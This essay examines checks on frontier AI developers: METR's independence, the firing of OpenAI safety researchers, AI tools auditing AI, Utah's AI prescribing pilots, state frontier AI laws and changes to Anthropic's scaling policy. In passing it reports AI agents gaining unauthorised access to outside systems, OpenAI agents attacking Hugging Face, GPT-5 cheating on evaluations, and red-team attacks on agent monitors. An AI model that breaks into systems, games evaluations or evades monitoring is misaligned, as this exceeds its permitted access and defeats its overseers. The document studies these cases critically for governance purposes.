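*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from the companies it evaluates but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through a grant from a RAND Corporation programme, to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

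METR's criticisms that autumn count against the suspicion that such ties would keep it quiet. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. The point about access is harder to answer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

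Employees can help an evaluator find what company documents omit by saying where to look. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited an investigation that found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

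The researchers dispute this. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at another company. Korbak reported being told that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

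The public record does not show which account is right. A company can legitimately dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, but one that wanted to limit what an evaluator learned could give the same reason. Either way, the remaining staff now have reason to be careful about what they tell METR, and METR cannot measure how much information it loses as a result.

### The political climate

Government testing bodies do not need a developer's permission to exist, but they depend on governments. In February 2025 the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary presented the change as a break with excessive regulation. Both bodies kept testing models, but the two governments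 had moved them in a similar direction within four months, so a problem that one government had made less of a priority was less likely to get attention from the other.

Companies face the same political climate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that supporting SB 53, California's law on the safety of the most advanced models, had been "politically perilous" for the company at a time when AI regulation was very unpopular. Amodei was defending Anthropic's record and had reason to stress the risk. But if regulators, legislators and companies all find it risky to raise a subject in the same year, having many separate bodies offers little protection.

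### When checkers delegate to AI

Checkers also face the bottleneck that led software developers to review less of each other's code. AI systems produce far more material than inspectors can read, so the inspectors turn to AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how evaluators used an AI system to go through the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The system detected many cases of cheating and helped them conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Public bodies and auditors also use AI this way. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration introduced an AI assistant called Elsa for tasks including reviewing clinical trial protocols and choosing which sites to inspect first. Later that year the Australian branch of the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the government for a review of an automated system of welfare penalties. Deloitte had used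 a language model in preparing the report, which contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic who read the report spotted the errors.

Sometimes the tool comes from the company under review, or is itself under review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a review by Claude of its misalignment assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code for this review. Mythos 5 was also one of the models the assessment covered. A model with that much access may well find errors that people missed, but a flaw in the model could affect both the risk it poses and its review of that risk.

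*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluators or with an algorithm that both firms share. The algorithm is somewhat more accurate than either firm's evaluators, so each firm gains by using it whatever the other does. Yet the two firms may hire worse employees overall than if both had kept their own evaluators, because the firm that picks second takes the next name on a list with the same mistakes instead of getting a fresh judgement of the remaining applicants.

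The same can happen with inspection. Suppose three agencies use human inspectors who each miss 40 per cent of problems, independently, so all three miss 6.4 per cent. An AI tool misses only 15 per cent, but this includes 10 per cent of all problems that it misses at every agency that uses it. Its other misses are independent between agencies. If one agency adopts the tool, and the human inspectors' misses are independent of the tool's, the joint miss rate falls to 0.15 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 2.4 per cent. The rate rises to 4.1 per cent when a second agency adopts it and to 10 per cent when the third does. Every agency could truthfully report that its own inspections had improved, although the public would have been best protected if only one had switched.

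Choosing tools from different suppliers would help if those tools made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same supplier or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their suppliers and architectures differed.

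*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. These studies relied mainly on tests with known answers. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for AI tools that inspect other AI systems in regulatory work, where shared errors could be more or less common.

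An episode at Anthropic shows the risk of relying on one search for evidence and the value of having a second way to find it. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company came across those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR.

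Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No human team could have read so much, but the search still relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude. The four incidents also had a common cause. They all happened in tests built by a single outside partner, where a setup error gave the model internet access even though it had been told it had none.

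### Whether independence can be built in

The evidence so far describes arrangements that people chose and could change. A field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much changing them might achieve. Factories there normally picked and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports how Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people re-measure a sample of the readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and their factories went on to pollute less.

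A fund of this kind for AI audits could collect a levy from developers without letting them choose who spends it. METR relies on donors instead, and its *Updates* for August 2026 report about $71 million in commitments over six months. That money eases the shortage of staff, but Gyges's objection about where donors' money comes from still applies. The Gujarat design would also be harder to copy in full. Anyone with the right instrument can measure a chimney's emissions again, but there is no agreed way to measure the risk that an AI system is misaligned, so a second auditor may repeat the first one's mistake in good faith.

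An inspector who uses a different method may therefore add more than another competent one who uses the same method. The three bodies with a common blind spot jointly miss 10.1 per cent of problems. Adding a fourth that misses 20 per cent and shares the blind spot leaves the figure at about 10 per cent. Adding one that misses half of all problems, but whose misses are independent of the others', cuts it to 5.1 per cent. METR has tried methods that rely less on a company's own account. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, and in October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found a new kind of weakness that reading a risk report probably would not have revealed.

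Such work requires access, and so far companies have granted it on terms they can change. Anthropic has promised embedded evaluators lasting access, but the company still decides whether to keep that promise. With a legal right to specified records, an evaluator could have insisted on the check of computing power that Anthropic dropped. A second evaluator with the same right could test the first one's conclusions without either of them publishing anything useful to rivals. Wider access also increases the risk of theft, because each organization that holds a developer's secrets is another place to steal them from. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, though it believes that neither exposed sensitive information.

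Protection for staff is the cheapest of these measures, but its value depends on which reports it covers. As passed in 2025, California's SB 53 bars large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with power to act. It does not cover reports to private evaluators, so a researcher who takes such a concern to METR, the body most likely to understand it, has less protection than one who takes it to the attorney general.

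## Whether experiments in many places teach fast enough

California could extend SB 53's protection to researchers who report to private evaluators, and other states could see whether more dangers came to light before copying the change. Advocates of polycentric governance count this kind of learning among its main advantages. The best-known statement of the idea comes from Louis Brandeis, a US Supreme Court justice, who wrote in 1932 that one state could "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

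Learning from experiments in many places takes more than the variety of rules and exchange of information that Carlisle and Gruby list. Governments need the legal power to try something new, and at least one of them has to risk failure. Somebody then has to measure the results, which requires a record of how things stood before and preferably a similar place where the rule did not change. Other governments have to resemble the first one closely enough for the results to apply, and be free to copy what worked. With AI, all this has to happen quickly, because the technology may change so much in the meantime that the lesson no longer holds.

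Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, point out that a central government can also experiment by running different policies in different regions. The case for many centres therefore depends on whether they would experiment more readily, or try more useful policies, than a single government would.

### Why governments leave experiments to others

Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, gave a reason to doubt that governments will experiment enough. A politician who tries a new policy takes the blame if it fails, while every other government can copy it without taking that risk if it succeeds. Politicians who want to stay in office may therefore wait for someone else to go first.

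To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose a reform has an even chance of working, costs $3 million to try, and is worth $10 million to each state that has it if it works. A state on its own would try it, because the expected benefit of $5 million exceeds the cost. Now suppose a similar state next door is already trying its own version. The first state can copy that version if it succeeds, so it still expects $5 million if it waits. Running its own trial would raise the chance that at least one version works from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth another $2.5 million to the state. That is less than the $3 million cost, so the state waits, even though the second trial would have been worth $5 million to the two states together.

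*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) describes a further problem, using a model in which governments choose which policy to try as well as whether to experiment. Each government picks a policy that suits its neighbours less well, so that they can't simply copy it and have to run their own trials, even when this means moving away from the policy it likes best. The more alike two governments are, the further apart they push their experiments, so states that differ somewhat may learn more from each other than near-identical ones.

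Other work is more favourable to Brandeis. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, finds that when there are many policies to choose from, a local government can learn more by trying something unique than by matching a neighbour, so governments that want to learn from one another try different policies. Callander and Harstad also cite research showing that successful policies spread among similar US states.

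Callander and Harstad's remedy is a central authority that later imposes one of the tested policies on every state. Each state then has a reason to experiment, and to choose a policy its neighbours could accept, because it wants its own policy to be the one imposed. The White House has urged Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, which means displacing them with a federal law, but that would create this incentive only if states expected Congress to choose among the policies they had tried.

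In these models, experimenting burdens the government that does it. For AI, this may be true only of stricter rules. A state that requires audits has to deal with companies' complaints, while one that lets AI do a professional's work may quickly gain cheaper services and a new business. If so, the theory implies that there will be too few experiments in adding oversight, but not necessarily too few in removing it.

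### Utah's test of AI prescribing

Utah is running experiments of the second sort. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created by the legislature in 2024, can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, announced a pilot in which AI prescribes acne treatment to adults in Utah. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the app produces a treatment plan within about 15 minutes. It can prescribe only low-risk topical treatments, and it must block some patients or refer them to a physician, including those who are pregnant or have severe acne.

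ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how the pilot removes oversight in stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician checks a 10 per cent sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a physician. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

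This design should catch common errors, since an app that treated one patient in ten badly would almost certainly do so within the first hundred. But it could easily miss rare harm. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of occurring among 100 patients and a 39 per cent chance among 500, so the pilot would more likely than not reach its last stage without one.

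A weaker system could also pass the agreement test by luck. An app that physicians would agree with 92 per cent of the time in the long run has about an 18 per cent chance of scoring 95 per cent or better on 100 cases, and about a 3 per cent chance on 300. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the standard as applying "across hundreds of cases", which would make it much stricter than a test on the first hundred patients.

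Suppose that in the last stage the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong in a way that patients don't notice. A 10 per cent sample has a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of the five (1 − 0.9⁵). Over three months the chance rises to 79 per cent, but by then 15 patients have had the wrong treatment. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for medicines where a mistake does lasting damage.

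Agreement with physicians is an uncertain measure. The physicians review a prescription that the app has already written, and people who approve a machine's proposals can become inattentive, as Anthropic's paid testers did when they let most of the dangerous commands through. Utah could test for this by adding a few wrong prescriptions to those the physicians review. Agreement also doesn't show that patients get better. The published design includes no comparison with patients who see a dermatologist or who go without treatment, although Nolla's main argument for the app is that it reaches people who would otherwise wait or go without.

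An earlier pilot indicates how slowly results arrive. In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system from Doctronic would renew prescriptions. In its update on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* after about three months, the state reported no serious safety incidents. But clinicians were still approving every renewal, and the state had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

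Utah did use the experience to change the terms. Doctronic could originally move to the second phase after 250 renewals in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medicines, so a good record with one group no longer counts towards another. The state also removed two drugs from the list.

In a letter of April 2026, another governance centre, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), complained that it had learned of the Doctronic pilot only once the system was live, and recommended suspending it immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and invited the board to look at the data. The board is only advisory, so it could not stop the pilot. But it now has a working group that reviews new proposals before approval,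 and physicians who were not part of the first decision can criticise the next one.

### Who can learn from Utah

Companies in the acne pilot send Utah monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports on disagreements, referrals and complaints. They must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the pilot then returns to full human review. Outside auditors and academic organisations examine anonymised records of the app's decisions. The public sees less, though Utah publishes the signed agreements and an annual report to the legislature. Anyone can request other records, but an official in another state would need help from Utah or the auditors to check how the app handled difficult cases.

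Utah's scheme would not stop a neighbouring state from allowing the same app without the stages. Each agreement covers one company and one product, and applies only in Utah. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that Arizona, Delaware and Texas also have programmes for trying out products under relaxed rules, and that authority over clinical AI remains unsettled there. Doctronic told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) in March that expansion to other states was "in the works".

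Another state could copy Utah's permission with a single decision, but to copy the safeguards it would need physicians, auditors and officials with time to read reports. A state in a hurry could cite good results from Utah as a reason to skip the first two stages. Those results would support skipping them only if the state's patients and medicines were similar to Utah's and the app had not changed. Physicians in Utah would also have caught some of the app's errors, so a low rate of harm in the first stage would not show that the app was safe without them. Utah's published agreements do make it easy for a careful state to copy the safeguards too.

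### What New York took from California

Rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, have spread between states before they could produce results. New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which was stricter than California's SB 53 in several ways. According to City & State New York (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over the bill by proposing a text almost identical to SB 53. She did so in 2025, before SB 53 had taken effect, so there was no experience with the law to draw on. Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

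Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The table draws on the clause-by-clause comparison in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| Provision | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audit | No | Yes | No |
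| Ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | Yes | No |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York adopted California's requirements that developers publish a safety framework and a report with each new model, along with its definition of catastrophic risk and the thresholds that decide which companies and models the law covers. It added a disclosure statement that large developers must renew at least every two years, a fee to pay for supervision, and an office that can write further rules.

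The result is disappointing as an experiment because the two states will mostly test the same thing. If New York had kept its audit, other states could have seen whether auditors found problems that companies' own reports left out. The two states' deadlines differ, but their effects will be hard to compare because the same few companies operate in both states. A developer that has to report an incident to New York within 72 hours has little reason to take 15 days to report it to California.

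Similar laws save companies from preparing two sets of documents. New York's law starts on January 1, 2027, a year after California's, so its officials can learn from California's first year. The most useful difference may be the rule-making power of New York's new office. If California's reports turn out to be vague, the office can ask for more detail without waiting for the legislature.

### Laws and doubling times

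Such laws have to keep pace with AI models whose time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

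Suppose a state takes two years to pass a law, apply it and evaluate the results. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double about 6.7 times in that period, growing roughly a hundredfold. A horizon of 27 hours would become about 2,700 hours, which is more than a working year. Utah's cycle is shorter. The first two stages of its acne pilot take at least 12 weeks, in which horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.7. They would grow tenfold over a full 12-month pilot, and a thousandfold over one that received both of the 12-month extensions Utah allows.

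The hundredfold figure is sensitive to the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent change either way would give growth of between about 67 and 170 times over two years. The horizons were less certain, and one kind of error could change them by a factor of 2.3. That is only about four months of progress at the current pace, so it matters little for a law that takes two years.

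A more important limitation is that METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks, and at a 50% success rate, which would be useless for prescribing medicines. Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A hundredfold longer horizon therefore doesn't make a model a hundred times better at diagnosing skin conditions, or a hundred times more dangerous. But it does suggest that evidence about which software tasks people can safely leave to AI may be out of date by the time a legislature acts on it.

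Other lessons last longer because they depend mainly on people and organisations, which change slowly. These include whether 72 hours is enough to describe an incident, whether officials read the reports, and whether staff trust a whistleblower channel. California and New York could learn useful things about these over two years even if every model were obsolete by the end. Their thresholds go out of date sooner. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and if developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computing, dangerous models could fall below the threshold while the reporting duties remained sound.

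Rules can also adjust without a new law. Utah's pilot goes back to full human review after a severe adverse event, and a company that misses its target cannot advance. Such rules depend on how the system performs rather than on what legislators expected when they wrote them. They work only while physicians can still judge the app's decisions.

### Keeping the ability to go back

Utah can end a pilot at any time, and the old rule applies again. This is a safeguard while few patients use the app, because the physicians who treated acne before still do. The office also says it is less willing to test uses where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

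Reversal would be harder if AI took over a whole field for many years. The loss of skills that Kulveit and colleagues describe could leave a state with too few physicians in recent practice to restore the old rule. This is a prediction, and neither Utah pilot has produced evidence of lost skills. Such evidence would not be expected yet, since the supervising physicians trained before the pilots began and a 12-month trial is too short for their knowledge to fade.

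The pilots' main measure might even hide such a loss. If physicians grew less skilled and deferred to the app more often, their agreement with it would rise, which would look like an improvement in the app. One remedy would be to have physicians assess a random share of patients before seeing the app's answer. This would help them maintain their skills and give the state a better test of the app than their approval of its prescriptions. The drawback would be losing the time the app was meant to save on those patients.

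Having many states helps too, as long as some of them wait to delegate. If Utah delegated acne treatment to AI and later regretted it, physicians elsewhere could treat its patients by video or help train new specialists. Each state that copies a successful pilot shrinks this reserve of physicians. The last few states to keep physicians in charge would maintain it for all the others, which would have little reason to pay them for it.

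## Limits that AI companies set for themselves

The leading AI developers act as governance centres when they publish limits on what they will train and release. But a company that holds back while its rivals press ahead puts itself at a disadvantage, and all the others benefit from its restraint. Because each company can change its own limits, they may not last once competition makes them hard to keep.

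Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest record. The company published it in September 2023 and had revised it seven times by the end of May 2026. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but Anthropic has a separate document for complying with such laws, so the scaling policy remains largely voluntary.

### The commitments of 2023

The policy used if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model. It called each set of safeguards an "AI Safety Level". It defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and higher levels largely blank because it could not yet tell what more capable models would need. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company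 had to pause training more powerful models.

This promise always had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk anyway. OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025.

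In a post introducing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had originally hoped its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition for launching a model. It had also hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards and then law. Whenever a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic hoped the evidence would help persuade rivals and governments to act as well. It hoped governments would be ready to help by the time models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone.

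Anthropic calls the spread of such policies a race to the top, in which rivals raise a standard because doing so helps them win customers, staff or market access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. Amodei reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

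Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that it can mislead. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice because they think the company expects them to, which would lead other employers to overestimate how much the practice matters. The mechanism also depends on what outsiders can observe. A recruit can see that a company publishes risk reports, but not whether it would halt a profitable training run.

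### What lasted and what did not

The record up to early 2026 was mixed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and California, New York and the European Union began to require such documents. To meet the requirements of its own third level, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It put the third-level safeguards into effect in May 2025.

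The thresholds worked less well. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high, and an extensive laboratory trial was inconclusive. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it was unsure of the risk, so it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

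Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and political priorities shifted towards competitiveness. The higher safety levels looked unattainable for one company. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

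Anthropic kept the commitments that a single company could afford. It says it introduced the third-level safeguards at reasonable cost, and publishing a framework costs little. It gave up the commitments that could have forced it to stop while others continued. The lender in the earlier example likewise kept human review only while it was worth the cost.

Anthropic's log of earlier versions includes some smaller concessions. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, when it first applied the third level, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, which it described as a minor revision. Other changes added to the policy, including a new threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help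 state weapons programmes. The log does not show that rivals caused any particular change, and there may have been good technical reasons for all of them, but Anthropic itself decided how far to relax the standard it had to meet.

### What replaced the commitment to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now mostly recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals on which it will grade itself, not "hard commitments".

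Some of the first goals were modest. On April 2, Anthropic announced that it had met two of them, including one to launch ambitious research projects on information security. Launching a project is little evidence that it will succeed, and Anthropic replaced this goal with more detailed ones.

The new policy also requires the company to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. A revision in late April gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, the power to request such a review and approve the reviewers. This is a stronger safeguard than a roadmap because people outside management can request a review that management does not want.

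An appendix on competitors keeps a narrower version of the pause. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would delay development if it both led the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant, and that it promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. The promise to delay requires nothing in a close race. It applies when restraint is easiest, because a company that is well ahead can wait without losing its place. The promise to match others is useful if another company moves first, but two companies that only match each other can stay at their starting level indefinitely.

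Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause when the policy did not require it. Anthropic confirmed in version 3.1 that it could do so whenever it considered this appropriate, but a company with no policy has the same freedom.

Defending the change, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors went ahead. If the most careful developer drops out, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world loses that developer's safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says it rejected the less honest option of defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it was bound to meet them, because this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

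Kaplan's argument is plausible for any one company, but every developer can make the same argument about the others. If they all accept it, none of them pauses, even if each would prefer that they all did. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had a different worry about the new version. He told Time that without thresholds that trigger a definite response, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that causes alarm.

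Mowshowitz objects to the strategy as a whole. Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI so that it can also lead on safety, and this draws rivals into both races. If even the best safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the safety gains do not justify speeding up the race to build more capable AI. Amodei concedes part of this, saying that a leading company can do more to raise others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

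### When Anthropic met its own threshold

The first big test of the new policy came on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Version 3.0 had described this threshold as the point at which AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, presumably because progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take.

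The 2025 version of the policy had a threshold based on a very similar measure. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would have needed, at a minimum, enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing the model. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to restrict or pause its work. By November that rule had been gone for more than eight months, and the declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company sold shares to the public for the first time nine days after the declaration.

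In his second essay on pacing, published the same month, Amodei proposed legislation including risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors without effective human control. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. So the company responded to its own warning mainly by asking for a law and making new voluntary commitments.

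The limit that Anthropic adopted when the danger seemed distant was therefore no longer in force when the company said the danger was close. Anthropic cited competition as one reason, along with ambiguous tests and an unhelpful political climate. Its warning still had some value to governments because it was public and came from a company with a lot to lose by issuing it. Anthropic also made the statement in a securities filing, where a company can be liable to investors for misleading statements.

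### Promises that depend on what others do

A company that is unwilling to hold back alone might do so if it could rely on its rivals. A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back that binds only while others do the same. A simple game with invented payoffs shows when such a promise can last. In each period, every company chooses whether to slow down or race, and earns the following:

| | The others slow down | The others race |
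|---|---|---|
| **The company slows down** | 3 | 0 |
| **The company races** | 4 | 1 |

If the companies play only once, each earns more by racing, whatever the others do (4 instead of 3 if the others hold back, 1 instead of 0 if they race). So they all race and earn 1, although they could all have earned 3 by holding back. If they play repeatedly, a company that races today also has to consider how the others will respond.

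Suppose all the companies agree to slow down, and to race for ever once they detect that anyone has broken the agreement. Let δ be the value today of 1 earned in the next period. If every company always slows down, each earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). A company that cheats earns 4 in each of the *t* periods before the others notice and 1 in every period after that, which is worth (4 − 3δ^*t*)/(1 − δ) today. Cheating earns no more than slowing down if 3 is at least 4 − 3δ^*t*, which means that δ^*t* must be at least 1/3.

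| Weight given to the next period (δ) | Longest undetected breach at which cheating still does not pay |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 periods |
| 0.8 | 4 periods |
| 0.7 | 3 periods |
| 0.5 | 1 period |
| 0.3 | None |

At δ = 0.8, a company that keeps its promise of restraint earns 15 in total. Cheating would earn it about 13.9 over four periods of cheating and about 15.1 over five, so it breaks its promise only if it can cheat for at least five periods.

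The weight δ depends on how long a company expects the race to last, as well as on its patience. A company that expects the race to end soon, because it or a rival is about to gain a decisive lead, has little reason to care what the others do afterwards, so restraint becomes harder to sustain as the prize gets closer. A bigger prize also makes restraint harder to sustain. If racing alone earned 7 instead of 4, δ^*t* would have to be at least 2/3, and at δ = 0.8 the agreement would hold only if the others noticed a breach after a single period.

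False alarms also weaken the agreement. Suppose that in each period there is a one in ten chance that the companies mistakenly conclude that someone has cheated, and start racing. Companies then expect less future benefit from honest restraint, and at δ = 0.8 the longest tolerable breach falls from four periods to three. The threat may not be entirely credible either, since carrying it out hurts every company. After a breach, they might prefer to forgive the cheat and start again, and a company that expects forgiveness has less reason not to cheat.

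Even when the condition holds, restraint is only one possible outcome. If each company expects the others to race, its best choice is still to race. The game implies that an agreement would need at least a definition of slowing down, a quick way to detect breaches, and a response to breaches that companies expect the others to carry out.

### The pacing pledges of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei argued that developers should slow the rate at which they improve AI. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet. Under his proposal, companies would keep training new models but take enough time to make each one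 safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it.

The plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of other developers, but the limits on the rate of progress depended on agreement from others.

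Rivals responded within hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know this was an attempt to shape regulation in their favour or an election-season stunt.

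In the game's terms, these endorsements amounted to agreeing that everyone would be better off earning 3 than 1. Almost any player would agree with that, including a company that planned to cheat. None of the endorsements set a maximum rate of progress, so no company could have shown that another was moving too fast.

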